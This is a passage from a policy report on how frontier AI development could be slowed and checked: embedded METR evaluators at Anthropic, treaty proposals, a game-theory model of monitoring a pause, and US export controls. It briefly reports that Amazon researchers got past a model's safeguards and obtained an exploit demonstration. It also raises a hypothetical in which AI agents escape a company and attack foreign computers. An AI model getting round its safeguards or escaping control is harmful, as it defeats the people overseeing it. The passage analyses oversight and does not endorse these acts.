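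Verification depends most on what the remaining staff now think they may say. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed will probably say less, whichever side was right about these three. Existing law does little to reassure them. SB 53 protects only reports to officials or inside the company, so it apparently wouldn't cover an informal warning to a METR evaluator. A standard could fix part of this by listing what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission.

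### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has taken a step towards making such checks possible. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It encourages staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

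Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to evaluators. Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak details of its architecture, but Clubic reports that the company tries to share those details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

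NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at this level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and have publication rights similar to METR's, but not its employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face.

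An embedded team can combine the other methods. For example, it can find a suspicious log entry, ask the person responsible about it the same afternoon, and check what the chips were doing. The drawback for the company is that outsiders learn a lot about how it works.

Outsiders with access equivalent to a risk team's could check a pacing rule much more reliably if that access included complete records of computing power and model use. Without those records, they could confirm that Anthropic has a waiting-period policy, but not that every research group follows it.

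The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports. If so, they could still find problems in the areas they examine, but the lack of reported problems elsewhere would be weak evidence that none exist.

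The embedded team had apparently published no findings by early December. METR's November study of Anthropic's pace began earlier, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate, but the study is still the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve.

The access changed METR's opinion. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR had already found that an earlier report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote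 that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic, the company that gave it access. But readers have to take much of METR's case on trust, because the terms of the study let Anthropic redact anything. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information from METR itself as too sensitive.

Incomplete information can mislead careful evaluators. METR changed its view of what might hold back Anthropic's progress several times as it received more detail, and it said it was still not confident in its assessment. The embedded team should be able to publish more because its redaction rules are narrower, unless Anthropic decides that those rules cover the facts that determine the pace of research.

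### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic says an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets this standard. It relies on donations, takes no payment for its evaluations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. However, AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, which METR uses for engineering and research as well as evaluations. If every developer withdrew that support, METR could still pay its staff but would have much less to evaluate.

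The main dispute has been over who controls what evaluators publish. Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October.

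Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it seeks only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

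The report on the Hugging Face attack shows how hard that line is to draw. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters. The researchers said the main conclusions had survived. If so, the edits did not falsify the report, but changes to tone and emphasis affect how urgent a finding seems to readers, and they can't be justified as protecting trade secrets.

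The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR had two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, and its embedded team does not share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects (METR 2026).

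Some of the safeguards under discussion would weaken verification. Having company staff observe the evaluators as they work could discourage employees from speaking freely. Barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time would protect secrets, but a pacing standard covers several companies, and someone has to apply the same test to all of them. Evaluators at different companies could instead agree on a common method and exchange only the results.

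METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication of assessments, with any redactions and limits on access disclosed. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

Anthropic concedes that its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. Banks get bigger teams with rotating staff, as Krell noted, which makes it harder for an examiner to become too friendly with the bank. METR has more freedom in one way, because bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential. American nuclear plants have had resident federal inspectors since 1978.

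The larger difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could withdraw its access. METR could tell the public if that happened, but it could not insist on staying. The White House accord would require Anthropic only to have some independent outside assessor, so Anthropic could replace METR with another of its choice.

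## What would a binding treaty add?

An evaluator that one company admits cannot demand entry to that company's rivals, least of all in China. A treaty could change that, because it would oblige governments to control every developer on their territory and could require them to admit inspectors. But it would bind only the governments that joined. The two that matter most, the United States and China, have so far agreed to little more than talking about AI and warning each other of serious incidents.

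### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty creates duties for states. Governments negotiate and sign the text, but most major treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them under its own constitution. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Each government must then make its companies comply, usually through a new law. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, for example, and Congress passed an act the following year that applied it to American companies.

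A developer that broke the limits in an AI treaty would be breaking its own country's law, and its government would have to punish it. If the government did nothing, other states would have a complaint against that government rather than the company.

US law could bind American developers without a treaty, but it could not slow the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A treaty that China joined would oblige the Chinese government to slow DeepSeek, and could let foreign inspectors check that it had done so.

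States can still stay out of a treaty, cheat on it or leave it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. That treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice, which is long enough for an AI developer to produce a new model.

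### The ozone treaty and the biological weapons treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about 1999. Members also had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later exports to them. A country that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers in member countries.

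The Montreal Protocol has an adjustment process that lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying it again. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind the rest. In 1990 members agreed that industrial countries would phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Developing countries got more time, as well as money from a shared fund. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

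Both features would suit an AI treaty. Members could refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, and they could lower a limit on computing power as better methods made each chip more productive. But CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes, whereas a developer that slows its research has nothing comparable to sell. Monitoring stations can also detect CFCs in the air, but they cannot detect AI experiments in the same way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

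The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no body to verify compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union, one of those five, joined the convention and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

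Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for six years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose trade secrets and biodefence work without catching determined cheats. AI developers already raise the trade-secrets objection against evaluators. AI research also resembles biology more than the CFC production controlled by the Montreal Protocol, because a small team can do important work in an ordinary building and the same experiment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. A treaty without inspectors might restrain a developer less than the evaluators Anthropic now accepts voluntarily.

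### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed proposal for an AI treaty. It calls for a halt that could last decades, which goes much further than slowing development. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

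The draft measures training by the total number of calculations a run uses.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance disclosure of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

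California's SB 53 applies only to training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, while the draft treaty would ban runs a hundred times smaller. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, since a large run may be harmless and a small one dangerous, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because they consider allowing a dangerous model much worse than losing some useful ones.

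Governments would also have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of that size would be too slow for a banned run. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to locate, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 would be quite difficult.

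A limit on computing power also weakens as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ calculations would take about 10²³, and the hidden cluster could train it in less than three months. The draft therefore bans research that would make frontier models more capable or undermine verification. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

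Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They reply that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That justifies comparing the dangers, but it doesn't make the surveillance safe, especially in countries where courts cannot restrain the government. The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to defend and the hardest to drop, because without it the limit on computing power would have to keep falling.

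The draft may also have come too late for its approach to work. It focuses on training because it aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and it would let monitored chips keep running existing models. But existing models already do part of that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of it, a treaty must also control how people use models, which requires more invasive inspections.

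Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities and could keep chips switched off if they had no reliable way to check them. Scher and colleagues compare this monitoring with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which covers more than 700 nuclear facilities. To protect secrets, the treaty would bar inspectors from removing data and could let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues accept that some information might still leak.

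A suspected secret site would be harder to inspect. The Executive Council would have to approve any search, and its decisions generally require the consent of both the United States and China. If that rule applied to searches, either country could block one on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block action under the Biological Weapons Convention. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies to look for secret sites.

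The penalties would start with diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and a ban on selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project to build superintelligence. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues think would deter cheating. The threat is much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, where sabotage of a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A false alarm that led to sabotage would also be far more dangerous than one that led to a fine.

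Scher and colleagues say that political support for the agreement did not exist in 2025, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries, without wider enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

### Li Gan's model of a pause

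Even good inspectors help little if they find a violation too late for anyone to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time two rival countries would have. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other, and both stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research.

The country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader provides 81% of its progress at first, but there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the lagging country cheated on the first day of the pause, it would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six. The leader would have that time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

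This response window shrinks because the agreement freezes the models but not the supply of chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research at a given level of AI, so that speed doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later starts with the same models but more chips. It would catch up in 8.6 months if it started after one year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. An outsider comparing the two countries' models would see the same gap throughout.

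Gan then asks whether the two governments would choose to comply. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, 1 if both advance, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI, the cost of development, and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does, and 40% if both do.

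If a country finds out in time that the other is cheating, it restarts, and both end up in a race. Let *m* be the average rate at which monitoring would detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of escaping detection throughout the window is *e*⁻ᵐʷ. A country does at least as well by complying when

2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 × *e*⁻ᵐʷ, or *m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*.

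A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
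|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The two payoffs are equal at month 18.9, the last point at which cooperation is sustainable in the model.

An agreement lasts longer if it also commits the country that is behind to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a full 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the example's 10% risk makes pausing more valuable and cheating less tempting. The countries can then cooperate with a window of 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

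Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when 4.2 months of the pause remain. The agreement doesn't break down then. A cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so this version of the model stops applying.

Other changes shorten the agreement or prevent it altogether.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the model supports cooperation |
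|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader could also cheat, and a secret advance worth 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

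Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the model, a country that started behind and cheated from the first day would overtake the leader during the freeze, but the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. If only reaching that level first mattered, this kind of cheating would not be decisive.

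The risk of catastrophe matters even more. Gan bases the timing on a takeoff scenario that puts the risk at 80% in a race, double the figure in the game. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating early would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Cooperation would then be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Deterrence in the example is also rather weak. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Raising that chance to 90% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre. However, it covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew an agreement repeatedly might have more reason to comply.

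The main lesson for treaty design is that a pause becomes harder to police if chips keep accumulating. Gan finds that growth in computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the end date most. The draft from Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council limit annual chip production, which should make the window shrink more slowly. The result also counts against a long pause with fixed inspection rules, because finding a violation within ten months would be soon enough on the first day but too late a year into the pause.

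### What governments have agreed so far

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to adopt mandatory tests before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

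Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the statement at its launch. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

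The statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It also does not call for a slowdown. Its signatories could still be useful in a later treaty as inspectors, buyers of AI or hosts of data centres, but they can't slow the leading American and Chinese developers on their own.

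President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Congress could pass a national speed limit over his veto but could not join an international one without him, because only the president can ratify a treaty for the United States. President Xi Jinping has been more receptive, at least in public. On 19 November he told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article, from a Chinese state newspaper, does not mention any offer by Xi to limit research or admit inspectors.

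The two governments have made some progress on communication. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up an incident channel, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both. But InfoCom noted that the announcement omitted the channel's starting date, which incidents would count, and what information each side would share.

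In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were still setting up a hotline so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Later that month, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from their talks included this promise.

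If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, the American government could use a hotline to explain that it had not ordered the attack. A hotline would not reveal a secret research programme, since each side decides what to report. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had already been negotiating over tests for years. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

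## What can export controls restrain?

Export controls are national laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons, and companies must obey them whether or not they agree. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, but a government doesn't need a rival country's consent to stop its own companies from supplying that country. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market in one evening. But a developer that trains a better model at home and uses it only there has usually exported nothing.

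### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations list controlled items, often by technical performance. An exporter compares its product with the list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one, and BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or set conditions.

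De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the thresholds in export rules, such as bit lengths for encryption, have been public for decades. Companies could therefore work out their duties even though the government kept its assessment methods secret.

BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security.

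The rules also cover goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American software or machinery can need an American licence before it goes to China. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence.

A wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale worth $500 million could cost the seller $1 billion. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. These penalties are far more severe than the fines in the state AI laws.

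### Chips, weights and access

Chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects that someone has to ship. Limits on chip sales directly slow foreign developers but not American ones. They may help American developers, since a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to someone else.

Weights are harder to control, because a developer can send them abroad as a file. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Export regulations exempt published software, so a developer probably needs no licence to release open weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, that could limit the government's power to license them.

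Remote access to a model is legally even harder to control. A foreign customer who sends a prompt to Claude gets an answer but does not receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

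Export controls can restrict work inside an American laboratory through the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. If BIS controlled a new model's weights, the developer would need licences for many of the foreign researchers who handle them. American citizens and permanent residents would be exempt, so the effect on the pace of research would depend on how many of the researchers needed licences.

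### The voluntary framework of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the White House began drafting an order in response. Early drafts would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before release. Industry figures and Trump's adviser David Sacks lobbied against this, and the final version shortened the period to "up to" 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

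*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to build a classified test of AI systems' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to those models before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose the partners. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

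### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

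At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

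Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

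Anthropic's later tests support its complaint about this flaw. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners something that a Chinese company already offered. The tests don't show whether Fable could do more dangerous things with its safeguards removed, which is presumably what worried officials.

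On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners that used Mythos. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, prompt reports of serious flaws and computing power for testing, although some of this work had already begun.

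The order restricted access to models and affected research only as a side effect. For two weeks Anthropic needed a licence before its foreign researchers could use its best models, which may have slowed some projects. But the reported terms did not stop its American researchers from using the same models to build the next ones.

The legal basis was also shaky. Lutnick relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use those grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. House members asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler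 later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

The government's best argument is probably that Chinese companies could copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access would then start to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. On 23 June, a company that used Fable and has staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, which Lutnick withdrew a week later.

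### Did the voluntary scheme become a licensing system?

On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release about two weeks later. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After what had happened to Anthropic, every developer knew what the government might do to a developer that refused a request.

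The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view from a different political starting point. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a licensing regime that was involuntary in practice. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. That may explain part of the appeal of an informal scheme, since there is no order to challenge if a company agrees to delay a release.

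Conner's description seems right for the release of models with a large jump in hacking ability. OpenAI submitted its plans, held back a product it had wanted to release openly, and waited for approval. The description is less accurate for the industry as a whole, because the government formally ordered only one company to withdraw anything. Sacks also said the order was meant for models like Mythos, not for incremental upgrades.

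The scheme passes one of the tests that purely voluntary standards fail, since a developer that refuses to cooperate could lose its product. But outsiders can't tell exactly what it requires, because the administration reportedly kept the framework secret after finishing it in early August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy also makes favouritism easier, because an administration could approve one company's model and hold up a competitor's without explaining why.

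OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors win customers abroad. This commercial cost does not necessarily slow a developer's research. The framework gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its release, but the order does not stop the developer from using the model for research during that time.

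### Chip sales to China

The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China as early as 2019. It added AI chips in 2022 and tightened those controls in each of the next three years, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it said it would grant the licences.

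In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first, and it limits an exporter's shipments to China to half of what it sells to American customers. It did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

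Smuggling weakens the limits further. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. One developer could build a very large training cluster with 140,000 chips, but the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which involves no shipment to China.

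Despite these leaks, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it credits to both their innovation and the export controls. The lead in finished models seems modest, even by Amodei's estimate. Kimi passed Anthropic's security test, but so did much weaker American models, so the test is little help in measuring the gap.

### Does preserving a lead make a slowdown affordable?

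A rival with fewer chips needs longer to catch up, which leaves more room for a slowdown. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead. In November, he again recommended cooperating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

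Gan offers a way to estimate how much longer. In the model behind the 36-month pause, the trailing country (the follower) needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan then weakens the follower in several ways.

| Change to the follower | Months needed to catch a leader that has stopped | Chance of a global catastrophe if the leader pauses as long as it safely can |
|---|---|---|
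| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 | 24% |
| It learns from the leader half as fast | 14.9 | 18% |

The middle two rows roughly represent tighter limits on hardware, and each gives the leader about six more weeks. Better protection of the leader's methods, in the last row, gives it almost three months. These figures leave out what the measures would cost and whether they would work. Even so, none comes near the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing.

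Preserving the existing gap in computing power may matter more than tightening export controls further. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, even without learning anything from the leader. So the strongest argument for chip controls is that removing them could erase the leader's advantage within months. The January rule loosened the controls, and the American government asked for money in return, not for any restraint by Chinese developers.

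Even with a lead, some kinds of slowdown are unsafe. Gan tests a rule resembling the waiting period, in which researchers must use an AI model from some months earlier. If the leader were alone, the rule would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The delay falls mostly late in the process, when AI models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to catch up. A steady limit works much better in Gan's model. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, the risk falls to 41%.

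Critics argue that the controls worsen the rivalry. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the 2022 chip controls as "aimed at kneecapping China's development of AI" and places them in a longer history of American antagonism. Amodei's essays combine proposals for cooperation with a wish to keep China behind, so Chinese officials could see a joint slowdown on those terms as a request to accept second place permanently.

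Amodei answered a version of this objection in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he was particularly concerned about a race between equally matched countries. Gan's model partly supports his view. In it, a follower with computing power closer to the leader's can catch up sooner after cheating. In one such case, the last month in which the model supports a joint pause falls from 18.9 to 2.5.

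But the model also supports the critics. Its main example gives each country an equal share of control over advanced AI if they race. If the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the last supportable month falls to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9. Export controls probably both widen the gap in computing power and raise the leader's expected share. Gan varies the two separately, so the model doesn't show which effect would outweigh the other.

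In 2026, China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls were in force, so the controls have not prevented all cooperation, though neither agreement limits research. For now, the controls seem more useful for an American slowdown of a few months than for a long one joined by China. They would help more with a joint slowdown if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for inspections.

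Breaching export controls has serious consequences, and companies can't opt out of them. These are the main strengths of export controls, and voluntary standards are weakest on both. The table compares export controls, voluntary standards and treaties on the five tests of whether a measure is binding.

| Test | Voluntary standard | Treaty | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the duty specific? | It can be, as with a 14-day wait, but most proposals set no rate | It can be, as with a ceiling on the size of training runs | Yes for listed chips; unclear for access to models |
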